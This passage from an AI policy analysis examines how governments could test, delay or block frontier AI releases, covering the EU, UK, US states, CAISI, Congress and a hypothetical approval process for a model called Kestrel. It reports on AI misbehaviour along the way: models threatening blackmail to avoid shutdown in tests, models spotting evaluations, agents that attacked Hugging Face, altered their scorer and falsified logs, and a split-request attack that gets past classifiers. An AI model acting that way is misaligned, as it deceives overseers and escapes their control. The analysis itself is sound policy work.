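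Europe's best example of a suspension came under a different law. On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. The authority published its reasons and a list of changes it wanted, including a way for people to object to the use of their data. OpenAI made enough of the changes to return on 28 April. This took longer than the Fable case, but the requirements were public and people outside Italy could still use ChatGPT.

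Britain has chosen to rely on expert testing rather than legal power over AI releases. Its AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, tests frontier models before and after release, and had examined more than 30 by the end of 2025. Developers give it access voluntarily. If the institute finds a flaw in the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable, for example, it can tell Anthropic but cannot keep Fable off the market until the flaw is fixed.

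This arrangement works better than one might expect because developers want the institute's help. A company learns about a weakness from people who will not exploit it, and the government can study models it could not otherwise see. Disagreements cause problems, however, because a developer that expects a bad result can give the institute less time, a different version of the model, or no access.

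### American states

California and New York have passed laws on frontier models, but neither law lets the state delay or block a model's release. California's took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model by the day they release it. They must also tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in immediate danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but requires incident reports within 72 hours.

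Legislators in both states had voted for stricter rules. A 2024 California bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass deaths, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in June 2025, but it was dropped in the changes Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated before signing the bill. Under the laws as enacted, Kestrel's developer could truthfully report that the model was dangerous and release it the same day.

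That judgment of the reports is a little unfair, because companies hesitate to publish evidence that a court might later use against them. California also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Trump's order covers release and the Chinese rules cover public services, so California's requirement is one of the few ways a government learns anything about what happens before a launch.

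The states may lose even these powers. In June 2026 a bipartisan group in Congress circulated a draft law that would create federal rules for AI and temporarily override certain state laws, according to Pillsbury. By then the Justice Department had also joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. A federal law could replace the reports that states require with something stronger, such as a statutory power to block releases, which Anthropic says it wants the government to have. If it only removed the state laws, developers would owe American authorities less information about their models than they do now.

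## Why may governments be poorly prepared to decide?

A government's power to block AI releases helps only if the government can tell which models are dangerous and decide in time. Many people doubt that today's governments can do either. One reason is the pacing problem, the tendency of law and institutions to change more slowly than the technology they govern. *The Moral Check* (Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali, 2026) traces the idea to Collingridge and to 2011 work by Marchant and others. The pacing problem differs from the Collingridge dilemma because a government can be too slow even when everyone knows what a technology does.

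Governments may also know too little, lack clear legal authority, have their own reasons to allow a model's release, or be unable to pass a law. If they do get the power to decide, they may abuse it.

### Laws take years

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal contained almost nothing about general-purpose models, so legislators added rules for them during the negotiations. The Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply a year later.

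The EU's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as software that sorts job applications, were due to start in August 2026. That July, the EU postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for some products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready. The first of these rules will therefore take effect more than six and a half years after they were proposed. Anthropic went from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 in five months, or about eleven weeks per version. At that rate, a company would release about 30 versions between the proposal and the first rules taking effect.

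In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares governments to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree. He worries that even governments' recent steps are at least a year behind the technology.

A law doesn't have to change with every model. The American drug law of 1962 still works because it set up a procedure and left the FDA to judge each drug. AI's speed of development is a bigger problem when legislators put technical details into the law itself, as the EU did with its threshold of 10²⁵ calculations, although it let the Commission change the number. The rules that the EU postponed cover particular uses of AI, while the duties for developers of frontier models started on time.

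Some of the delay was also deliberate. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early can entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for proof can leave people unprotected. Amodei says that detailed laws written in 2023 or 2024 might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks, so Anthropic supported only transparency rules at that stage. Light rules also suited Anthropic as a young AI company, but his argument is reasonable, because nobody could have written a good test for Mythos's hacking ability three years before Mythos existed.

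### The developers know more

If Kestrel turns out to be good at breaking into power stations, its developer will know first. Officials may learn of it only if the developer tells them.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, concluded that the federal government was "largely unprepared" for the AI model Mythos despite more than a year of warnings. The White House hastily set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends the country's critical infrastructure, still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release.

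The main American testing body is CAISI, which the administration recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It is much smaller than its British counterpart.

| | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a temporary loan | About $80 million |
| Staff | Less than a third as many as the UK institute | More than 100 technical staff |
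| Pay | Up to about $250,000 on federal pay scales | £65,000 to £145,000 for most offers |
| Testing so far | More than 40 evaluations | More than 30 models |

The British budget in the table is based on *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press article published by ABC News, which puts CAISI's $10 million at about an eighth of the UK institute's funding. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also counts the loan and puts the British institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's. The Institute for Progress calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year on testing to devote the same share of its budget to it as Britain does.

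In July, the UK institute warned that cheap tests can understate a model's hacking ability, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A model that fails to break into a network after an hour of computing may succeed after a week. An agency with little money could therefore test Kestrel competently and still wrongly conclude that it was harmless.

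Pay is a less convincing explanation for the American weakness. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* says that federal pay is a fraction of what companies offer even to average AI specialists. But British salaries are no better, judging by a copy of a job advertisement on Jobs Radar, yet the AI Security Institute has hired senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It attributes this partly to an unusual structure that lets it work like a startup inside the government.

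CAISI has been much less stable. In April the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor resigned within months, and the head of CAISI's parent agency is now also its acting director. In June, according to Transformer, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. These conditions make it hard for CAISI to recruit people at any salary.

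CAISI does have some relevant knowledge, however. NIST, its parent agency, says that CAISI has evaluated unreleased advanced models. CAISI also employs some of the best technical people in Washington, such as Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. Governments also have knowledge that companies lack, particularly about nuclear weapons and foreign spies.

The bigger problem may be that decision-makers don't use what CAISI knows. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model behind Fable and Mythos days before the June suspension, but that the results had little influence. The decision resulted from a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. This makes it harder to accept the government's claim that the suspension was based on CAISI's evaluation.

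### Powers made for something else

The Fable 5 order relied on export rules because no American law lets officials recall a dangerous AI model. Agencies that stretch old laws in this way are now more likely to lose in court.

For 40 years, under a doctrine called Chevron deference, American courts accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous law if it was reasonable, even if the judge would have preferred another. LawAI's *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* (2024) gives the example of a law that let the Department of Energy set efficiency standards for "small electric motors". Manufacturers argued that a motor of one to three horsepower was not small. The court found "small" ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, so the department won.

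The Supreme Court ended this doctrine in June 2024. Judges now decide for themselves what a law means. They still consider the agency's view but follow it only if it persuades them.

This change especially affects AI because the relevant laws are old. Suppose the Federal Trade Commission tried to stop Kestrel's release on the ground that selling a model with weak safeguards is an "unfair" practice. The commission would have to convince a judge that the best reading of that wording, which dates from 1938, covers a computer program that might help someone attack a hospital. Its lawyers might advise against trying, even if the commission were right.

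Congress can fix much of this by granting powers explicitly. LawAI suggests that a law could authorise the Commerce Department to decide what counts as a "frontier model". A court would then ask only whether the department had stayed within the discretion Congress gave it. The end of deference also has the advantage of giving developers a better chance against officials who claim powers the law doesn't give them. The EU shows that legislators can write explicit powers over AI models into law when they agree to.

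### Reasons to say yes

A government that blocks Kestrel may lose tax revenue and investment, and voters are more likely to notice a cancelled data centre than a disaster that never happened. Sometimes the financial interest is direct. In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell some of its advanced chips to China if the US government received 25% of the revenue.

National rivalry also pushes governments to avoid delay. In its 2025 AI plan, the Trump administration said the United States was "in a race to achieve global dominance" (Wilson Center, *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*, 2026). Jay Clayton, who now leads the Super Intelligence Force, has rejected a pause because other countries are carrying on with AI (WBOI, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, 2026). The concern is legitimate, but an official who thinks this way will count every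 delay as a loss before seeing any test results.

The AI industry also lobbies hard, as it did against Trump's voluntary order in May. In August 2025 investors and executives, including OpenAI's Greg Brockman, launched a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation.

Finally, governments want to use the models themselves. An intelligence agency that relies on Kestrel to find security holes has a reason to want the model early, and perhaps to keep others from having it. This interest can bias a government's decision toward or against release, and it may have done so when the White House opposed wider access to Mythos.

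Some of these pressures also favour control. A government worried about China has good reason to make companies protect their weights from Chinese spies. Anthropic has promised "substantial financial backing" for its legislative proposals, which include a government power to block models, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money. Large developers may also find strict rules easier to cope with than their smaller competitors would. Voters want more caution too. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and wants a slower AI race, cites polling in which 67% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly.

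### Congress after the elections

By the autumn of 2026, public concern about AI had led to little action in Congress. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that agreement was hard to reach and that Trump still opposed regulation. Two weeks later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a joint bill before the elections.

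On 3 November, Democrats won control of the Senate, as PBS News' *Democrats take control of the Senate after winning key midterm races* (2026) reported, and they also won the House of Representatives. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). That figure combines two issues, so some of these voters may have cared more about their electricity bills than about dangerous models.

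*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the Democratic majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, because a minority can otherwise refuse to end debate. If every Democrat supported an AI bill, it would still need four Republican votes. Wiblin thinks this is probably achievable, since Republican senators such as Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn have already pushed for action on AI.

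The president's veto is a much bigger obstacle. Congress can override it only with a two-thirds vote in both chambers, which would require the votes of at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Democrats also disagree among themselves over licensing, liability and taxation, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, which predicts that many proposals will not become law before the 2028 elections.

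Some people welcome the veto. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that the veto will push Congress towards light rules that address the main concerns without sacrificing innovation. A narrow law that both parties support would also be more likely to survive the next election.

Congress can still do several things without defeating a veto:

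- It can pass measures that both parties already like. Wiblin's candidates include protecting model weights from theft and tightening controls on chip exports. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from July 2026, would make developers report serious safety incidents to the government within 72 hours.
- It can attach AI provisions to a bill that the president can hardly refuse, such as the annual defence bill.
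- Its committees can demand documents and question executives under oath. This needs no new law and would directly reduce the government's ignorance. Leading House Democrats have already asked five companies to report safety incidents within 48 hours.
- The Senate can reject nominees for senior posts.

Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) concludes that Congress can investigate, fund, delay and decline, but probably can't enact a different AI policy without the president's signature. So in the next two years, the United States is more likely to get better information than a legal power to block AI releases. Even increasing CAISI's funding isn't simple. In June a House committee considered a bill to establish the agency in law, but a procedural rule limited the funding to $20 million, and supporters had to drop amendments that would have raised it.

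A shocking incident could change this quickly. Wiblin thinks it would take something at least as alarming as the attack on Hugging Face to change Trump's mind or produce a majority large enough to override him. He expects many of the politicians involved would then know little about AI, and some would simply want to punish the companies. He therefore wants people to draft good laws now, while they have time to think.

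### A power that officials could abuse

Suppose the president dislikes the people who run Kestrel's developer. Officials could hold up the release for three months, citing secret test results, while a friendlier company wins the customers. They could also approve a dangerous model because its owner is a political ally. Outsiders would struggle to prove that either decision was political.

There are already reasons to worry about CAISI's independence from the White House. Transformer reports that the White House removed Burns from CAISI partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI's leaders to report informally to one of its offices. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move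 to White House*, which cites The Information. A White House official said CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where officials make decisions about AI.

That explanation is plausible, given how little attention anyone paid to CAISI in June. Moving closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money. But the move also makes it easier for political staff to soften or bury a finding, and outsiders are less likely to notice now that CAISI has stopped publishing its assessments.

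The danger of abuse is a better argument against a vague power to block releases than against having one at all, because the government has already restricted Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6 without such a power. A law could make abuse harder than it is today by listing the permitted reasons for blocking a release, requiring officials to publish their evidence where possible, and letting developers appeal to a court. Amodei's proposal would limit the power to four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated AI research that speeds up the other three. He also wants protection against political favouritism. These limits would do little to prevent abuse if judges accepted every claim by officials that national security was at stake.

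### Acting fast and deciding well

Governments can sometimes act quickly. The Fable 5 order took effect within hours. About two years after its founding, Britain's AI Security Institute had the biggest testing team of any government-backed AI body in the world, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025). That is the government's own claim, but DSIT, the department responsible for the institute, also reports that the institute has access agreements with the major frontier developers. Those companies would not have agreed to this if they thought its staff were incompetent.

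The pacing problem is not inevitable. A government can hire experts within a couple of years and issue an order in an afternoon. But a fast decision can still be bad, and the Fable 5 order appears to have been both, based on the public evidence.

The FDA could authorise Covid-19 vaccines quickly in part because it had told companies beforehand what evidence it would require. No American agency had published a comparable standard for Fable. Preparing in this way may matter more than legislating quickly.

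Governments have done little to test whether they are prepared. The national security think tank CNAS (2025) divides readiness for AI into situational awareness, agility in making policy, and the ability to respond to incidents. In June 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA ran what it called the federal government's first tabletop exercise on AI security, in which more than 50 experts from agencies and companies talked through a simulated attack on an AI system. After a second exercise that September, CISA published a guide to sharing information about such attacks. The exercises tested incident response, but not whether officials could decide to hold back a model. They also didn't prevent CISA from being left without access to Mythos two years later.

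Audits have found gaps too. The Government Accountability Office's *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2024) examined federal agencies' assessments of the risks of AI to critical infrastructure, such as energy and water systems. It found that none had fully worked out how likely each harm was and how serious it would be. The Wilson Center's more recent audit found significant progress on the 103 recommendations in the administration's AI plan, but that progress doesn't show that officials could cope with an emergency. A useful exercise would give them conflicting test results for a fictional Kestrel and two days to decide.

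### Building a more capable government

In August 2026 the Institute for Progress published 23 proposals for managing the automation of AI research. It was responding to a letter from more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, who wanted the US government to help develop ways of slowing that automation. The institute was not convinced that a slowdown was necessary yet, and looked for preparations that would be worth making even if the danger turned out to be small.

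Its central proposal is to give CAISI 184 staff and at least $84 million a year, roughly the price of one F-35 fighter jet. CAISI would have a direct line to a senior official in the White House or the cabinet, and could place staff inside AI companies. There they would see major research projects and internal uses of models that the government now learns about late or never. CAISI would also organise outside evaluators, advise on export controls and pay companies to do urgent safety work.

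The institute also wants the White House to decide which agency does what. The Commerce Department would lead on frontier AI, using CAISI's expertise. The National Security Agency would help companies with security, and the Treasury would handle risks to banks. Intelligence agencies would pay more attention to Chinese AI and to foreign spies inside American AI companies.

CAISI would then write guidelines for a period of very rapid AI progress, stating which levels of risk are unacceptable and what companies and officials should do when a model reaches one. The institute thinks the planning matters more than the exact text, because government and industry would have worked through the problem in advance.

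The proposals would help with some of the six weaknesses much more than with others.

| Weakness | What the institute proposes | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Slow laws | Guidelines written in advance | Faster decisions, but the guidelines would not bind anyone |
| Too little knowledge | More money and staff for CAISI, people inside companies, laws on disclosing risks | Large |
| Unclear legal authority | Legal duties to report risks and incidents | Small, because officials would get no new power to block a release |
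| Reasons to say yes | Payments to companies for safety work | Small, and closer ties could make officials less critical |
| Divided politics | Measures that are useful even if the danger is small | Moderate, though Congress must still provide the money |
| Abuse of power | A rule against creating regulators that are likely to be misused | Moderate, because CAISI would still depend on the White House |

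The money may not cover enough computing if the British institute is right that the most informative tests are expensive. In its earlier costing, the Institute for Progress set aside 8% of staff and overhead costs for computing, which comes to less than $6 million a year out of $84 million. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a larger version of CAISI with its own high-security computing facilities. It would cost $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up.

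Either version would make the government much better informed. CAISI's staff might see Kestrel months before its release and warn the president that same day that it was dangerous. But if the developer disagreed, the president would still have to persuade it or stretch an old law to cover the model.

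## What would an institution that approves AI releases have to do?

To stop Kestrel without relying on persuasion or an existing law, officials would need a new law that specifies who can refuse permission, on what evidence, and by when. The most detailed proposals for such a law come from Anthropic, a company it would regulate. Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework* in June, and in November Amodei set out five principles for legislation that go further. Anthropic understands the technology better than almost any legislator, but it could gain or lose a lot of money depending on how strict the rules are and which companies they cover.

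### Whom the rules should cover

The simplest rule would cover every model whose training took more than a certain number of calculations. Developers know roughly how many calculations they will use before they start training, so there would be little dispute about which models the rule covers. California's vetoed 2024 bill set the threshold at 10²⁶ calculations. A common criticism of the bill, discussed in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), is that computing keeps getting cheaper, so the rule would gradually have covered models far behind the frontier. Legislators tried to fix this by adding a minimum training cost of $100 million.

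Ball and Ramakrishnan also think a model is the wrong thing to regulate. AI products often combine several models with other software, and their abilities depend partly on that software and on how much computing power they get while running. Kestrel might be harmless as a chatbot, for instance, but dangerous as an agent. But rules about particular uses, such as sorting job applications, put costs on the businesses that adopt AI and may miss the most worrying risks of frontier systems.

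Ball and Ramakrishnan would therefore regulate companies, such as those that spend more than a set amount each year on AI research and development. In the United States, only five to ten firms build frontier systems. A regulator could examine everything such a firm does, including how it guards its research secrets and whether it would notice an employee sabotaging a safety system. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict the firms' duties should be.

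Anthropic's framework combines the two approaches. It would cover a developer that trains models using more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The two financial limits could exempt a dangerous model. Suppose a firm of thirty people trains a cheap imitation of Kestrel on Kestrel's answers and publishes the weights. The firm is far below both limits, but its model might be almost as dangerous as Kestrel. A rule based on capability would cover that model, but nobody knows what a model can do until someone has tested it. One compromise would require large companies to test every new frontier model and forbid anyone to publish the weights of a model they have good reason to think is dangerous. Anthropic accepts that a threshold based on capability may make sense once dangerous models become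 cheaper to train.

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, thinks rules of this kind would entrench the biggest companies. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he argues that rules aimed only at firms with large legal teams let those firms write the rules and shut out everyone else. But under Anthropic's thresholds, a start-up would be exempt until it was earning or spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year. His objection is stronger against the technical standards written after a law passes, because the companies with the most specialists will have the most influence over what counts as a good test.

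### Which decisions should need permission

In June, Amodei proposed regulating frontier models like aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration can ground if they are unsafe. He wanted to make testing mandatory, which Trump's order had not done, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

The framework that Anthropic published alongside his essay is weaker than the comparison suggests, because a government agency would mostly react to releases instead of approving them beforehand. When a developer released a significantly more capable model, it would publish a system card describing the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. It would also publish a report on its overall risks at least every six months. The agency would read these documents together with an independent evaluator's review. If it found a violation, it could seek fines or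 a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem. In extreme cases, it could seek limits on a model already in use.

Amodei asked for more in November. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a very hostile commentary, he wants risk assessments before training and internal use, and he wants the government to be able to block training, internal use or release through a defined administrative process.

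There is good evidence for reviewing the models that companies use internally. METR reported on 5 November that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, and that most of the acceleration was due to AI. Anthropic had not released the models behind the acceleration, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. An agency that looked at models only when they went on sale would have missed them. METR has argued since January 2025 that testing models before release does not adequately manage AI's risks.

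Requiring permission to start training is harder to justify, because there is no model to test yet. An agency could still check the company's plans, such as how it will prevent theft of the weights and stop agents from reaching the internet during training.

### What the developer should have to prove

A drug maker has to prove that a drug is safe and effective before selling it. Anthropic's framework instead leaves most of the burden of proof with the government. To prevent abuse, one of its suggested safeguards would stop the agency from acting on its own view of how dangerous Kestrel is. The agency would have to establish one of four violations:

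- The developer has not completed and published the required documents or evaluation.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's review found that the model, even with its safeguards, poses a significant risk of catastrophe.

Another suggested safeguard would then require the agency to persuade a court. Suppose the developer and its evaluator both judge Kestrel safe, but CAISI's tests suggest that it isn't. The agency would have to challenge the evaluator's qualifications or access, even though its real objection is that the evaluator reached the wrong conclusion. (This problem wouldn't arise if a government body did the evaluation, which Anthropic says would be ideal.) These limits make sense for most models, because officials might misuse a wider power. But once tests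 show that Kestrel can break into hospital networks, its developer should have to show that its safeguards work, since it is in a much better position to do so than the government.

The usual way to do this is with a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Kestrel's developer might claim that offering the model on its own computers, with its current safeguards, won't make it much easier for criminals to break into networks. To support this claim, the safety case would need to contain at least the following:

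- what Kestrel can do with its safeguards off, when skilled testers try hard and have plenty of computing power
- who might misuse it and how, including dishonest employees and customers
- how often each safeguard fails against people who know how it works
- how quickly the developer would notice a failure and respond
- what the developer would have to observe to conclude that its claim was wrong
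- the objections of any staff who disagreed, with the answers they received

A long document can satisfy such a list without proving much. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that the risk from its models automating research was very low. Its models scored so high on most of the relevant tests that the tests no longer measured their limits, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. The sample was small, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers from such surveys.

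In its June framework, Anthropic proposed that public risk reports should let readers reach roughly the same conclusion about the risk as someone with all the company's information. This is a demanding standard, and Anthropic's own August report probably fell short of it. METR compared the public version with a private one and found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

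### How far to trust the tests

Tests can miss a danger or suggest one that isn't there. In July 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute criticised many scheming evaluations, which test whether a model would secretly act against its developer's wishes. Some relied on anecdotes and had no control conditions, according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* The institute compared the evaluations to 1970s studies in which researchers read too much into chimpanzees' use of sign language. In one well-known test, models threatened to reveal a man's affair to avoid being switched off, but the researchers had set out to make them do it and had closed off the other options.

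The researchers reply that an extreme test shows what a model can do, even if it doesn't show what the model will usually do. A bad result on such a test is a good reason for a regulator to investigate further, but a poor reason to refuse permission without other evidence. Tests of hacking ability are easier to interpret because a model either gets into a practice network or doesn't.

Models may also behave differently when they notice that someone is testing them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, showed signs of this in about 13% of automated scenarios, according to LiFO's *«Νομίζω ότι με δοκιμάζετε»*, a Greek news report. A model that recognises a test tends to follow its rules more strictly, so the results can make it look safer than it is. Anthropic responded by making the tests more realistic. A regulator could also compare the test results with records of how the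 model behaved when the company's staff used it for ordinary work. Neither remedy would reliably expose a model that was always careful, which is one reason to keep monitoring models after release.

### Kestrel's application

No government has a full procedure for approving AI releases yet, so the dates and numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a law requires permission at five points.

| Decision | What the developer must show | Time limit | If the agency misses it |
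|---|---|---|---|
| Start training | Plans for testing, containing agents and protecting the weights | 14 days | Training starts |
| Use Kestrel internally | Early test results and controls on agents | 14 days | Use begins on a sealed network |
| Give it to selected partners | Tests without safeguards, and checks on each partner | 30 days | Partners get access |
| Release it to everyone on the developer's computers | A full safety case and attacks by outside testers | 60 days | A named senior official must decide within ten days |
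| Publish the weights | Evidence that Kestrel is safe with its safeguards removed | 90 days | The weights stay private |

A regulator that can miss a deadline without consequences has little reason to hurry. But if a missed deadline always means automatic approval, as it did at the FDA before 1962, a dangerous model might be released because staff were away. The result of a missed deadline could instead depend on whether the decision can be undone. The agency should also pause the deadline while it waits for information from the developer. Otherwise, a developer could gain approval by answering slowly.

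Kestrel finishes training on 1 March. Testers switch off its safeguards and give it a week of computing time for each attempt, and it breaks into 12 of 20 practice networks modelled on hospitals. Its predecessor broke into two. The agency lets the developer's staff use Kestrel on a sealed network but does not let them run agents that can reach the internet. In April, forty makers of hospital software get access so they can fix their products.

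On 1 May the developer applies for general release. Its classifiers are supposed to block requests for help with attacks, and outside testers make 300 attempts to get past them, all of which fail. The true success rate could still be about 1%, a rough upper limit that statisticians get by dividing three by the number of failed attempts. At that rate, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). Real attackers might do better by learning from their failures, or worse if the developer closes their accounts.

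The agency then gives a second team the details of how the classifiers work. This team splits an attack into thirty harmless-looking requests, sends them from three accounts and gets into seven networks. On 10 June the agency refuses general release. It publishes its reasons but tells only the developer exactly how the attack works.

The developer appeals, arguing that models already on sale could do the same, much as Anthropic did over Fable. The appeal goes to three specialists who had no part in the refusal and have 14 days to decide. They try the attack with those models, which fail on almost every network, so they uphold the refusal. The developer could still go to court but decides that fixing the weakness will be quicker. It builds a monitor that connects suspicious requests from different accounts, which stops the second team's attack, and the agency approves the release on 15 July.

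The agency refuses permission to publish the weights, because anyone could remove the safeguards, and without them Kestrel got into 12 of the 20 networks.

### What the delay costs

Kestrel reaches the public four and a half months after its training ended. Anthropic held back Mythos for about as long by choice. But a hospital that only wanted Kestrel to summarise patient records has had to wait just as long, and some patients may have had worse care as a result. Amodei makes this complaint about medicine, where he says drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process. He worries that the process will collapse under the number of new treatments AI helps to discover.

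The agency can reduce the loss by approving part of an application. In April it could have let the public use a version of Kestrel that refused nearly everything related to hacking. Programmers would have found this version irritating, as they did with Fable, but the hospital could have used it for its summaries.

A bigger problem is that companies may release new versions every eleven weeks. A 60-day review would take up most of that time, and the agency would soon have several reviews running at once. It would need to reserve full reviews for large changes. Anthropic's rule for system cards is a sensible test of which changes are large, because it applies when a model is materially more capable than the developer's earlier models or has materially weaker safeguards. For smaller changes, the developer would only have to notify the agency.

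### After release

Approval should come with a duty to report incidents, and the law has to define them carefully. Anthropic's framework gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", which is far too long when an attack is still going on. One clause covers a model's escape from its developer's control, but only if the escape kills or injures someone. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they attacked Hugging Face, so that clause would not have covered the attack. Another clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. It might have applied, because Rosenbacke and colleagues report that the agents altered the program that scored them and falsified their own activity logs. The law should define incidents so that the best-known example is clearly covered.

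Suppose criminals use Kestrel in September to break into a hospital billing company. The agency could order the developer to switch off Kestrel's advanced coding functions for new customers that evening. The order would lapse after 14 days unless a court upheld it, which is similar to what Anthropic suggests for emergencies. Hospitals could still use Kestrel to summarise records. The Fable order, by contrast, led Anthropic to switch off two whole models.

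### Who should do the checking

The agency can leave some of the testing to others. Amodei would accept testing by either a government body or private organisations that the government licenses and inspects. The private option is known as regulatory markets. He also wants evaluators to work inside AI companies, as some bank supervisors work inside banks.

| | Public agency | Licensed private evaluators | Embedded evaluators |
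|---|---|---|---|
| Comparable system | Aviation safety | Company audits | Bank supervision |
| Who pays | Taxpayers, or a levy on developers | The developer, or a shared fund | Donors pay METR, but a shared fund could take over |
| When they see a model | When the developer applies | When they start a review | During training and internal use |
| Power to stop it | Yes, if the law grants it | Only if the law requires their approval | None so far |
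| Main danger | Too few experts | Developers choose the most lenient | They depend on the company they watch |

A public agency has the clearest authority, but it may depend on the industry for expertise. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing do some of the checks on its own 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes. If an agency with decades of experience had to rely on a manufacturer, an AI agency with a few dozen specialists would be under great pressure to do the same.

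Licensed evaluators could grow faster than a government body and pay higher salaries, but a developer will prefer an evaluator who demands little of it. Enron paid Arthur Andersen millions of dollars to audit its accounts, Andersen approved them, and both firms collapsed. Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. Random assignment would remove most of the reason to please a developer, although each new evaluator would need time to learn how the developer's systems work. A fund that all developers pay into could cover the evaluators' fees.

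Only embedded evaluators are likely to notice a problem with a model that the company never plans to release. But they may become friendly with the people they are watching, or discover something alarming and have no power to act on it.

These arrangements would work best together. Embedded evaluators could watch training and internal use, licensed firms could attack the safeguards, and a public agency could decide whether to approve the release. A developer that won over one of them would still have to convince the others.

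### How companies have kept their promise of access

In September, Amodei promised evaluators access similar to an employee's and said they should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Altman also committed OpenAI to giving evaluators access, as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

According to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies still wanted strict control over what evaluators published. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to competitors, and one idea was to have employees watch the evaluators work. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it was asking only to remove confidential information from reports, not to approve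 their full text.

Anthropic announced an arrangement with METR, an outside evaluator, on 15 October. Six METR employees now have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, and that METR can publicly object to the redactions.

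METR is the only evaluator with this much access. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, has the lowest of three levels of access and needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, was supposed to be the first embedded evaluator, but in October CNA said Anthropic's partnerships with everyone except METR were at an early stage.

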